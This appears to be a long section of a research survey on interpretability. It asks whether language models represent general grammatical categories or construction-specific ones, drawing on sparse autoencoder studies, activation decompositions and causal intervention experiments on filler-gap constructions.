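The supervised scores show that the activations contain the concepts in a form an SAE can use, so most of the shortfall comes from how top-k SAEs learn. The shortfall doesn't show up in reconstruction quality. On ModernBERT, the top-k SAE explained 98.0 percent of the variance, more than the supervised SAE's 96.8 percent.

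The last three models in the table are language models, and their gap is only 1.5 to 6 points. A gap this small can still mean a poor match, because each occupation is the subject of only about one sentence in 77. Suppose that in a sample of 7,700 sentences, a feature ranks all 100 sentences with *actor* as subject above 98 percent of the others. The remaining 2 percent are 152 sentences, so a threshold low enough to include all 100 *actor* sentences also includes those 152, and precision is only 0.40.

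These concepts are also much closer to Croft's slots than to UD's tags, since each is a word in one position of one sentence pattern. The SAEs therefore make errors on specific categories as well as general ones, and an SAE may be as much the cause of a feature's poor fit to a construction as of a poor fit to ADJ.

Recovery also depends heavily on settings that nobody knows how to choose for a real model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues generated artificial data from 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4 percent of them when it kept 20 features active, but only 23.4 percent when it kept 50. Another method, Group Bias Adaptation, is designed to cover a chosen range of feature frequencies. It recovered every feature when that range was right, but only 3.9 percent when it was wrong.

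Even with the right settings, an SAE may not recover the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them, but BatchTopK, which sets the number of active features as an average over many inputs, recovered only three features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 percent and three other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent, although all four explained about 71 percent of the variance.

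Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. Adjectives are about as common in GUM as the most frequent features were in this simulation, so rarity alone is a poor explanation for a missing adjective feature. But the simulated features occurred independently of one another. A real attributive component would occur mostly with the adjective component, and that co-occurrence leads to absorption.

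### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, but researchers can keep the model fixed and change the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the SAE's starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the overall similarity of their directions. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction).

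Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only 30 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia-160m shared 42 percent. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a dictionary still appeared in no other. ReLU SAEs shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent agreement.

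Bondielli and colleagues needed 81 features for ADJ, using a dictionary of the same size trained on the same model, though not necessarily on the same part of it. Training with another seed would probably give a different set of adjective features. The number might still be similar, because many different sets of narrow features could cover the adjectives equally well. Before arguing that one of these features corresponds to a construction, researchers should check that it appears again with other seeds.

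Unshared features can still be meaningful. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal and formal writing, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Yet the closest feature in the other dictionary responded to punctuation and short connecting words. A feature for adverbs of frequency, such as *often* and *sometimes*, did have an almost identical counterpart. Both features are narrower than a UD tag, so narrowness alone doesn't make a feature unstable.

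Stability also doesn't prove that a feature is free of distortion, because comparing seeds can identify accidents of one training run but not a bias that affects every run. The reduction from 1.6 to 1.0 active features is the same whatever the starting weights, so absorption could produce the same narrow adjective features every time. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main reason their dictionaries differ, because longer training and fewer active features per token both increase absorption, yet both made the dictionaries agree more.

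Changing the dictionary's size is a better way to look for such a bias. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the inserted features reduced the reconstruction error, so they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others mostly repeated what it already contained. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest.

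Some features in the larger dictionaries combined several features from the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate the reason with colored shapes. Three colors and three shapes require six general features, with two active for each object. Nine combined features, such as "blue square", can describe the same objects with only one active at a time. A large dictionary can therefore learn combined features instead of general ones even when, as here, neither property implies the other. A dictionary of grammatical features might likewise have one feature for plural subjects instead of separate features for plurals and subjects.

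The team also tried to undo such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. If the attributive-adjective feature has the direction $g + a$, a meta-SAE should split it into a part shared with other adjective features and a part shared with attributive nouns. Such a split would be useful but not conclusive evidence of absorption, since the meta-SAE has its own sparsity bias and explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions.

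### Untrained models and random dictionaries

A feature can also match a label for reasons that have little to do with what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on the randomized models' activations. They had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to judge which marked tokens activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the descriptions worked about as well for the random version as for the trained one. The gap between the two versions was larger in the smallest models.

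A random network can still give *the* a different activation from *dog*, because each word has its own input vector. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the descriptions performed at about chance. Features of the random models tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range.

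A feature that fires only on *the* would match DET fairly well even in a model that had never learned any grammar. Researchers could repeat Bondielli and colleagues' tag analysis on an untrained copy of the model and see how much better the trained model does. The comparison would be most informative for ADJ, because no short list of words covers most adjectives.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and made parts of the SAE random instead. They fixed the decoder's directions at their random starting values in one version and did the same with the encoder's weights in another. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance. Their main comparison, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, gave these scores.

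| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classification from single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they appear, because the restriction on the decoder's movement was quite loose. A direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8, at which point it would combine the starting direction, with a weight of 0.8, and a learned orthogonal direction, with a weight of 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the SAE could still learn a lot. When the team fixed the decoder completely, the variance explained dropped from 0.79 to 0.58.

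The version with a fixed encoder is the most relevant to treebank labels, because a feature's F1 score depends only on where it fires. In one comparison, single features from this version classified texts with an accuracy of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the fully trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random activation patterns gave three quarters of the improvement over guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will fit almost any label by chance.

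The classification tasks covered subjects such as professions, news topics and languages, so the result may not carry over to parts of speech. The typical feature was also much worse with a fixed encoder, and only about 30 percent of those features had descriptions with an accuracy above 0.7. Still, anyone who reports the best adjective feature in a trained dictionary should also report the best one from a dictionary with a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, and don't reject the method itself.

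### Newer designs and groups of features

Better SAEs may solve the problem. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of features, each of which must rebuild the activations on its own. The smallest set has no room for many kinds of adjective feature, so it does better with a single feature that fires on all adjectives. Larger sets can then add the attributive component. This discourages absorption, but the small sets are narrow dictionaries, which makes them prone to hedging. *Feature Hedging* reports that adjusting the weight of each set in the training objective improves the balance between absorption and hedging, though both remain.

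In the simulation by Korznikov and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE was one of the designs that recovered less than a tenth of the features when feature frequencies varied. The simulated features had no hierarchy, however, so this didn't fairly test the design's main purpose. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss other designs that build in links between parent and child features, or use multidimensional subspaces instead of single directions. The value of these designs for grammar depends on whether they capture the intended distinction, and a lower reconstruction error can't show that they do.

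Another reply is that researchers should look at groups of features. In the narrow dictionary from the opening example, the $g$ feature has a recall of only 0.40, but it and the $g + a$ feature together fire on every adjective and nothing else. More generally, Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is absent, since other features may carry it.

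Absorption can explain why ADJ needs many features. If it were the only problem, pooling those features would match the category almost perfectly, but the groups that Bondielli and colleagues pooled had far too many false alarms. Hedging could cause some of them, though it should be relatively mild in a dictionary this large.

The choice of group also needs a control. With thousands of features and a treebank to train on, a classifier can assemble a group for almost any label, including one that the model doesn't use as a category. A stricter test would form groups without the labels, for example from features with similar decoder directions, and then compare them with the tags. If one of these groups matched ADJ on new text, it would be much better evidence of a general category than a group that a probe had selected to match the tag.

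### How far narrow features should shift the odds

Suppose a researcher searches a large dictionary and finds only narrow adjective features. Because training favors such features, this result is likely whether or not the model has a general adjective category. As an illustration, let its probability be 0.80 if the model has a general category and 0.95 if it has none. These numbers are guesses, not estimates from the experiments. Starting from even odds, the probability that the model has no general category becomes

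$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.80} \approx 0.54$$

The finding raises a neutral observer's probability from 50 to 54 percent. Repeating the search with five seeds wouldn't raise it much further. Five independent results of this kind would bring it to 70 percent, but SAEs with the same design and objective share the same bias, so their results are far from independent.

On the same guesses, finding a general feature would be more informative. The probability of finding one would be 0.20 if there is a general category and 0.05 if there isn't, so finding one would raise the probability of a general category from 50 to 80 percent. This assumes that researchers have ruled out chance matches by comparing the feature with the best match from a random dictionary.

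Some observations would separate the explanations better than a count of narrow features.

| Observation | If the SAE has split a general category | If the model has only construction-specific categories |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions of the narrow adjective features | they share a component that does not come from meaning | they share little beyond similar meanings |
| Gaps in the broadest adjective feature | narrower adjective features fire in the gaps and contain its direction | no feature covers most adjectives apart from such gaps |
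| A large dictionary with weaker sparsity | a general feature appears or its gaps fill in | the features remain separate |

The check on meaning is necessary because Croft also expects adjective slots to overlap, as they suit words for properties. *Sharpness* is a noun but names the same property as *sharp*, so a component that appears on both is probably about meaning. The dictionary in the last test should be large. In a small one, hedging can merge related features, which might create a general adjective feature that the model doesn't have.

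If one of these results had, again as an illustration, a probability of 0.70 with a general category and 0.20 without one, it would raise the probability of a general category from 50 to 78 percent. But a shared component might be present in the activations without affecting what the model predicts. An even better test would be to change that component and see whether the model's behavior changes in several adjective constructions.

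## Measurements of graded and word-specific grammatical structure in models

Researchers can avoid the biases of sparse autoencoders by measuring a model's activations directly. If word-specific or graded structure also appears there, the autoencoder can't have created it. Several recent studies find such structure, but it doesn't always count against general categories.

### Splitting an activation into word, class and combination

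*Walk* can be a noun (*a long walk*) or a verb (*they walk home*). A model with a fully general verb category might add the same "verb" component to its activation on *walk* as to its activation on every other verb. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how far models depart from this simple scheme. For each word $i$ and class $c$, they averaged the activations over many sentences to get a vector $M[i,c]$, which they split into four parts:

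$$M[i,c] = \mu + \alpha(i) + \beta(c) + \gamma(i,c)$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha(i)$ is the word's contribution in every class, and $\beta(c)$ is the class's contribution for every word. The combination term $\gamma(i,c)$ is the remainder, such as an effect specific to *walk* as a verb. The invented example below uses two words and a single number from the activation.

| | Noun | Verb | Word average |
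|---|---|---|---|
| *walk* | 16 | 10 | 13 |
| *drink* | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Class average | 12 | 8 | 10 |

The overall average is 10. *Walk* averages 3 above that and nouns average 2 above it, so the predicted value for *walk* as a noun is 15. The actual value is 16, so the combination term is 1. Nouns are 4 higher than verbs on average, but the difference is 6 for *walk* and 2 for *drink*. Without a combination term, it would be 4 for both.

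Houghton and colleagues measure the size of each part by its squared length. In the example, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, so the word accounts for 64 percent of the structure, the class for 29 percent and the combination for 7 percent.

A remainder also includes sampling noise. The team therefore split the sentences into two halves, estimated each part separately in each half, and took the dot product of the two estimates so that unrelated errors would cancel on average. On artificial activations with no combination term, this method wrongly detected one about 5 percent of the time, as expected for a 95 percent confidence interval.

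### A learner with no exceptions to learn

Houghton and colleagues also trained small neural networks on artificial languages with 60 words and four classes. In some of these languages, the effects of word and class added up, so no word behaved specially in any class. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, still formed a detectable combination term in 45 percent of runs. The term was tiny, and its median in the widest networks was about 0.6 percent of the structure.

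For example, suppose a unit receives 1 for *walk* and −1 for *drink*, plus 1 for a noun and −1 for a verb. The totals are 2 for *walk* as a noun, 0 for *walk* as a verb, 0 for *drink* as a noun and −2 for *drink* as a verb. These totals contain no combination term. ReLU changes the −2 to 0, and the resulting outputs of 2, 0, 0 and 0 have a combination term of 0.5 for *walk* as a noun. A purely linear network can't produce a combination term from additive inputs.

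These networks show that word-specific structure can arise without irregular behavior. Usage-based linguists expect this for frequent words, but every word in these languages was equally frequent, so frequency can't explain it. A small combination term in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything special about a word.

### Results from six language models

The team then examined three sizes each of Pythia and OPT-BabyLM, a family trained on a much smaller corpus of language suitable for children. From six English UD treebanks, they took 78 word forms that occur at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb. They also compared 49 nouns as subjects and as objects. The table gives the range across the six models at the deepest layer.

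| Part of the structure | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Combination | 10–25% | 5–9% |

All six models have a class component shared across words, as we would expect from a general category. They also have a combination term, which is almost absent at the input layer and grows with depth. For nouns and verbs, this term is at least 17 times the median in the artificial networks, so ReLU arithmetic alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the artificial networks have one hidden layer, so they are only a rough guide to transformers.

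These figures also show how much the change from noun to verb differs between words. In Pythia-1.4B, the class component accounts for about a quarter of the squared length of that change, and the combination term accounts for the rest. If the word-specific parts are unrelated, the changes for two words have a cosine similarity of about 0.25, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The changes therefore have something in common, but a single verb direction describes each of them poorly.

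This counts against both extreme positions, since part of how the model represents a word's verb use is shared with other verbs and part is specific to that word. But the 78 forms can all be either nouns or verbs, and words like *dog* or *happen* might behave more uniformly.

Some of the combination term may come from meaning. *Walk* means much the same as a noun and as a verb, while the noun *book* can mean something people read and the verb can mean to reserve. Such differences between words would produce a combination term even if the grammar were fully general. This might also explain why the term is smaller for subjects and objects, since a noun usually keeps its meaning in both roles. Repeating the analysis with only words like *walk*, *run* and *swim*, whose nouns and verbs are related in similar ways, would help separate grammar from meaning.

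Houghton and colleagues tested what the combination term contains by removing the word component and the shared class direction, then training a probe to distinguish each word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was 94 percent accurate in Pythia-1.4B, where chance was 50 percent. They conclude that the combination term carries class information. But the probe worked within one word at a time and could use a different cue for each, so its success doesn't show that there is a second general signal for verbs.

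Context is another possible source, since only the preceding words can distinguish *walk* the noun from *walk* the verb in a left-to-right model. The team found that the activation on the preceding word explained only 8 to 21 percent of the combination term, but they report no such check for the class component. Nouns often follow *the* and verbs often follow *to*, so part of that component may come from the preceding word. Croft might then say that the component represents a slot rather than a word class.

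The measurements also help to explain why sparse training favors narrow features even though the general component is real. In Pythia-1.4B, word identity accounts for about 19 percent of the variation in activations on these words, class for 2.4 percent and their combination for a further 6.8 percent. A feature for *walk* as a verb could therefore capture up to 28 percent of the variation with a single active unit, while a general verb feature could capture 2.4 percent.

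### Memorizers that appear to have classes

A shared component doesn't prove that the model uses the class as a unit. A learner could store each word's verb use separately, and these records would still be similar because verbs occur in similar contexts. Averaging them would give a nonzero $\beta$ for verbs even though the learner had no verb category.

The same problem affects evidence from the order of learning. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that GPT-2 began to distinguish verbs like *give* and *sell* from verbs like *go* and *walk* about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within each class. They concluded that it learns abstractions first.

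Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, showed that a pure memorizer can produce the same order. Their simulated learner keeps a separate record for each of 71 verbs and estimates the probability that word $t$ follows verb $v$ as

$$\hat P_v(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t \text{ after } v) + k}{n + kV}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations for that verb and $V$ is the vocabulary size, here 1,000. A larger $k$ makes the learner more cautious, because it acts as if it had already seen every word $k$ times. With $k$ at 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98 percent of runs. With $k$ at 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70 percent. The learner had no classes in either case.

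Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that word knowledge and class knowledge are separable in a network. Much of what a model learns about *give* is also true of *sell*, so learning the word involves learning about its class. The same caution applies to the decomposition, because the researchers sort the words by UD tag before they average. The formula therefore describes how activations vary with those tags, but it can't show that the model sorts words that way. Showing that the shared component helps the model use a new word would be better evidence.

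### Distances between dative sentences

English speakers can choose between *She gave the boy the book*, with a double object, and *She gave the book to the boy*, with a preposition. In *Meaning-infused grammar*, Rakshit and Goldberg (2025) tested whether Pythia-1.4B separates the two constructions more clearly when people strongly prefer one. They used 5,000 sentence pairs with 200 verbs. People had marked their preference within each pair on a slider.

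They divided the sentences into five tiers by strength of preference. *Maria asked him some questions* is a double-object sentence from the strongest tier, and *Michael took the woman the blanket* is from the weakest. They averaged each sentence's activations over its tokens and reduced the result to 150 dimensions. For the double-object sentences $X$ and prepositional sentences $Y$ in a tier, they then calculated the energy distance:

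$$\mathcal{E}^2(X,Y) = 2\,\overline{\lVert x-y\rVert} - \overline{\lVert x-x'\rVert} - \overline{\lVert y-y'\rVert}$$

The bars are averages over pairs of sentences. The distance is large when sentences from different constructions are much farther apart than sentences from the same one. In nearly every layer, the distance was largest in the tier with the strongest preferences and fell with each weaker tier. A second measure gave the same order, as did tests on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Rakshit and Goldberg conclude that the model has graded representations of constructions, as usage-based grammar predicts.

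The greater distance could instead come from differences in vocabulary. In the strongest tier, the double-object sentences come from one end of the preference scale and the prepositional sentences from the other. The two sets will therefore tend to have different verbs, since *give* favors the double object and *donate* and *explain* favor the preposition. They will also differ in other ways that affect preference, such as how often the recipient is a pronoun. In the weakest tier, the vocabulary of the two sets should be much more similar.

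Suppose the construction always shifts the activation by 1 unit. In the weakest tier, the words add no further difference, but in the strongest they add a shift of 2 units at right angles to the first. The total distance then rises from 1 to $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.24$, although the construction's own shift is the same in both tiers. Comparing the two versions within each sentence pair would remove most of this problem, because both have the same verb and nouns.

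Even if the effect remained under that control, a graded preference between constructions would not show that membership in them is graded. Rakshit and Goldberg point out that every sentence in their data clearly belongs to one construction or the other. According to *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), Joan Bresnan and colleagues modeled the speaker's choice between these two distinct constructions as a probability that depends on about ten factors, such as whether the recipient is animate.

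There is better evidence that models use graded information about particular verbs. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) used priming, the tendency to repeat a recently used construction. They took activations on the verb from contexts full of one construction and added them to the activation on the verb of a new sentence. This made Llama-2-13B favor the same construction in the new sentence, at least from the middle layers onward. The effect also depended on the original verb's bias, or how strongly the model prefers the prepositional version with that verb.

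The team found a direction in the added activations that tracks this bias, then edited the activations along it. When they reversed the bias, for example from 0.8 to 0.2, the relation between verb bias and the model's choices reversed too. Giving all the verbs the same extreme bias nearly eliminated the differences between them. The effect of these edits is much stronger evidence than the regression's fit, because a regression with 50 dimensions and only 22 verbs could have fitted almost any set of biases.

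Activations from prepositional contexts still favored the preposition more than those from double-object contexts did. The model therefore uses both a graded property of each verb and a distinction between the two constructions.

### Letting the categories emerge

All these studies start with categories that linguists have chosen. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to let a model's own categories emerge. They trained a classifier on activations from ELMo and BERT to decide only whether two words were linked in a UD tree, without telling it the names of the relations. The classifier had to make this decision through 32 unnamed classes:

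$$P(\text{link} \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\log \sum_{i=1}^{32} e^{W_i x}\right)$$

Here $x$ represents the pair of words, $W_i x$ is the pair's score for class $i$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A high score for any one class is enough to predict a link. Training also encouraged the classifier to use many classes overall but to assign each pair clearly to one.

The resulting classes matched UD relations poorly, with a clustering F1 of 0.19 for BERT and 0.29 for ELMo. A BERT classifier trained on the relation labels reached 0.84. The activations therefore contain enough information to recover UD's relations, but training without labels produced different classes. BERT's classes tended to group subjects, objects and other dependents of verbs together.

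For semantic roles, such as who does something and whom it affects, the emergent classes were finer than the annotation. BERT had the equivalent of about 19 equally common classes, compared with about 9 in the annotation, and split the main roles into several classes each. This may reflect differences between verbs, because the meanings of the annotation's numbered roles depend partly on the verb. The same method, which used no sparse dictionary, thus produced categories broader than the labels in one task and narrower in the other.

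Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity but low power. If a familiar category emerges without labels, it is probably prominent in the activations, but a category that fails to emerge may still be there. The test also can't show whether the categories are graded, because training pushed the classifier to put each pair in a single class.

More recent work uses simpler clustering. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) groups the activations of models trained on program code, then compares the groups with syntax labels. *Reduplicative constructions in Mandarin* (Wu, Tseng and Baayen, 2026) applies a similar method to word embeddings of 1,010 Mandarin expressions that repeat a two-syllable word, either syllable by syllable (AABB) or as a whole (ABAB, as in *taolun taolun* 'discuss a bit').

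They sorted the expressions into ten clusters without using the construction labels. One cluster contained only AABB forms, and another contained only ABAB forms used for things like congratulations and politeness, but the other eight were mixed. Guessing the most common construction in each cluster would be right 83 percent of the time, while a classifier trained on the labels was right 96 percent of the time. Constructions can therefore match unsupervised clusters as poorly as UD relations do, because the clusters also follow meaning.

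### From graded activations to graded categories

Suppose a direction in a model's activations separates nouns from verbs, and some words lie in between. Either graded or discrete categories can produce this pattern.

*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) shows that a model can make graded predictions even when the categories in its training language don't overlap. The researchers trained small transformers on an artificial language of 250 words, each belonging to exactly one of five categories. A word from category M always preceded one from N, and a word from P always preceded one from Q. The smallest model learned this almost perfectly. When it was given artificial inputs along a line from the average M word to the average P word, its predictions shifted smoothly from N to Q.

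Some gradience of this kind is unavoidable because the model's output changes continuously with its input. If the output favors N at one end of the line and Q at the other, it must favor neither somewhere in between. Intermediate responses are therefore not evidence for or against the categories. It would be more informative to know where real words lie on the line and how abruptly the output changes around them.

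A word can also fall between two classes because researchers have averaged its different uses. *Semantic Space of Parts of Speech* (Milička, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) mapped common words in five languages using embeddings with one vector per spelling. English nouns and verbs blended mainly because of words like *laugh* and *kisses*, which can be either. A spelling that is a noun half the time may well end up halfway between the two classes, even if its class is clear in every sentence. Houghton and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging *walk* as a noun and *walk* as a verb separately.

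Not all the overlap comes from mixed uses. In Russian, the adjectives that overlapped with verbs were all short forms, which can be predicates but can't modify a noun, much like English *alive*. UD tags both short and long forms as ADJ. This overlap supports categories based on slots, but it doesn't show that membership in them is a matter of degree.

Reducing many dimensions to two or three can also make classes seem less distinct. *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics* (2026) reports two word classes that are well separated in the full space but not in the two-dimensional map.

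A graded activation may also reflect uncertainty about the next word. If a feature for noun modifiers is active at half strength on *stone*, this may mean that a noun has a 50 percent chance of following, rather than that *stone* is half a modifier.

A sparse feature that switches on sharply doesn't prove that the model has a discrete category, because the cutoffs in TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders can make a gradual change in the model's activations look like a sharp boundary.

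Graded activations show that the model keeps more information than a treebank label contains. If changing a graded value also changes the model's grammatical choices, as in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, an account based on labels alone leaves out something the model uses. Aarts could accept both points, since his classes are discrete but have better and worse members.

A stronger test would compare words such as *living* and *alive*, which are similar in meaning and frequency but differ in where they can occur. The test sentences would be chosen so that the words before them leave little doubt about the structure. Researchers could measure how far each word's activation lies along a shared adjective direction, then check how readily the model accepts the word in other adjective constructions. A steady rise in acceptance along that direction would support a graded category, while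 a sudden jump would favor a discrete one. If there were no relation, that would suggest the direction tracks something else.

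## Interventions that test sharing across constructions and languages

Averages and clusters can show that a model's activations on many adjectives have something in common, but not that the model uses it as one category. A transfer test gives better evidence of whether it does. Researchers find the part of an activation that controls the model's predictions in one construction, then change that part in another construction. The change should work about as well there if the model relies on a general category, and do nothing if each construction has its own category.

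A transfer test separates the two views better than label matching does, because some label or slot will fit almost any feature. The researcher chooses the direction before looking at the second construction, so nobody can adjust the category afterwards to suit the result.

The best evidence of this kind concerns filler-gap dependencies, not word classes. In *I know who the man liked*, *who* is the object of *liked* but appears at the start of the clause, leaving the position after the verb empty. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty position the gap. Questions, relative clauses and several other constructions contain gaps, and most theories of grammar treat these constructions as related.

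### Distributed alignment search

Most of these studies use distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues. It starts with two sentence openings that differ in one respect. The source is *I know who the man liked*, which a model should continue with a period. The base is *I know that the man liked*, which it should continue with an object such as *him*. Researchers run the model on both and record its activations, $s$ and $b$, at the same layer and the same word, for example *man*. They then replace $b$ with

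$$b' = b + \big((s - b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

where $a$ is a direction of length 1. The new activation $b'$ has the source's value along $a$ and the base's values in every direction perpendicular to it. The model then processes the rest of the base sentence as usual. If $a$ carries the information that a gap is coming, the model should now predict a period after *I know that the man liked*.

Training adjusts $a$ to maximize the probability of the source's continuation and keeps the model's weights fixed. Researchers learn a separate direction for each layer and each position in the sentence. To test transfer, they apply the same $a$ to sentence pairs from another construction without further training.

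They measure the effect with a log odds score. Let $y_s$ and $y_b$ be the continuations that suit the source and the base, and let $P$ and $P'$ be the model's probabilities for the base sentence before and after the swap:

$$\text{odds} = \log\frac{P(y_b)}{P(y_s)} + \log\frac{P'(y_s)}{P'(y_b)}$$

If the swap changes nothing, the two terms cancel and the score is 0. If before the swap *him* was ten times as likely as the period, and after it the period is ten times as likely as *him*, the score is $\ln 10 + \ln 10 \approx 4.6$. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, treat scores from 3 to 6 as moderate effects and scores above 8 as strong ones. A score of 8 means the swap changed the odds between the two continuations by a factor of about 3,000.

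### Seven English constructions

*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) applied this method to seven constructions in Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The last column of the table gives each construction's count in the 16,622 sentences of the English Web Treebank.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
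|---|---|---|---|
| Question after *know* | *I know who the man liked* + period | *I know that the man liked* + *him* | 308 (with *wonder*) |
| Question after *wonder* | *I wonder who the man liked* + period | *I wonder if the man liked* + *him* | (see above) |
| Main-clause question | *Who did the man like* + question mark | *Did the man like* + *him* | 82 |
| Relative clause | *The boy who the man liked* + *was* | *The boy and the man liked* + *him* | 504 |
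| Cleft | *It was the boy that the man liked* + period | *It was clear that the man liked* + *the boy* | 20 |
| Pseudocleft | *Who the man liked* + *was* | *That the man liked* + *it* | 6 |
| Topicalization | *Actually, the boy the man liked* + period | *Actually, the man liked* + *the boy* | 6 |

The team also tested the directions on two controls. The first was number agreement, as in *the boy that the man liked is* and *the boys that the man liked are*, which spans a similar distance but depends on number instead of a gap. The second compared verbs like *ran*, which take no object, with verbs like *liked*. Its continuations were again a period and *him*, so a direction that only promoted periods or suppressed pronouns would affect this control too.

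In the main experiment, the team learned directions from six constructions and tested them on the seventh. In one-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly more strongly to the new construction than to either control, at every position. The scores also depended on whether the filler was animate (*who*) or inanimate (*what*). The next table gives average scores for the 1.4-billion-parameter model at the best layer for each position, calculated from the team's regression coefficients.

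| Position of the swap | Known construction, same animacy | New construction, same animacy | Known construction, other animacy | New construction, other animacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 4.04 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 0.54 |
| *the* | 3.97 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 1.83 |
| *man* | 2.99 | 1.95 | 1.59 | 0.95 |
| Verb | 11.55 | 10.83 | 7.09 | 6.77 |

Moving to a new construction halves the effect at the filler. At the verb, it reduces the effect by only about 6 percent, which isn't statistically significant. The fillers vary a lot, from *who* to *the boy*, but by the verb all seven constructions require a missing object. The verb row is therefore the best evidence here for a general category.

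Changing the animacy weakens the intervention's effect far more at the verb, by about 39 percent, even within a known construction. No standard account of gaps gives animacy such a role. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to the "lexical boost" in human speech, where priming is stronger if some of the words recur. A simpler cause may also contribute. Changing *who* to *what* changes the expected pronoun from *him* to *it*, and a learned direction that suppresses *him* may suppress *it* less.

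When the team learned directions from one construction at a time, rare constructions tended to benefit more from other constructions' directions, and those from common constructions transferred slightly better. The team suggests that models see common constructions often enough to develop robust ways of processing them, then reuse these for similar but rarer constructions.

That account is tentative because there are so few constructions, and two of them don't fit a simple effect of frequency. Pseudoclefts and topicalization are equally rare, but pseudoclefts benefit greatly from other constructions while topicalization benefits little. Relative clauses are the most common construction but transfer poorly to the others. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to similarity. Pseudoclefts begin with *who* or *what*, like questions, while topicalization begins with a full noun phrase.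 They also found more transfer between constructions that shared properties such as the type of filler or the kind of phrase containing the clause.

Transfer was weak between simple sentences and sentences with the gap one clause further down, as in *I know who the nurse said that the man liked*. A direction from one-clause sentences was effective through *nurse*, where a left-to-right model has not yet received any input that distinguishes the two types. Its effect dropped at *said* and partly recovered by *liked*. A fully general gap category should have transferred better across the extra clause.

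### Checks on the search

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that produces the desired change, so it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, point out that earlier researchers got substantial effects with it even in models with random weights. They also found that some pairs of constructions in the seven-construction data share many of their possible continuations and others share few, so transfer partly reflects word overlap. The agreement control has almost no such overlap with the gap constructions, which makes it too easy to beat.

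*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested learned directions on sentences with new vocabulary and a new template. The directions generalized poorly, probably because they had picked up details of the training sentences. Kumon and Yanaka then used activation patching, which copies a component's whole activation from the source sentence to the base sentence and needs no training. These results were consistent across old and new sentences. In Pythia 1B, gaps in all seven constructions depended on a few of the same attention heads (components that move information between words) in the middle layers.

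This supports sharing, but these heads may help the model follow sentence structure in general, not just gaps. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified three of them, the model usually became better at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with gaps. It also became better at agreement between a subject and verb separated by other phrases.

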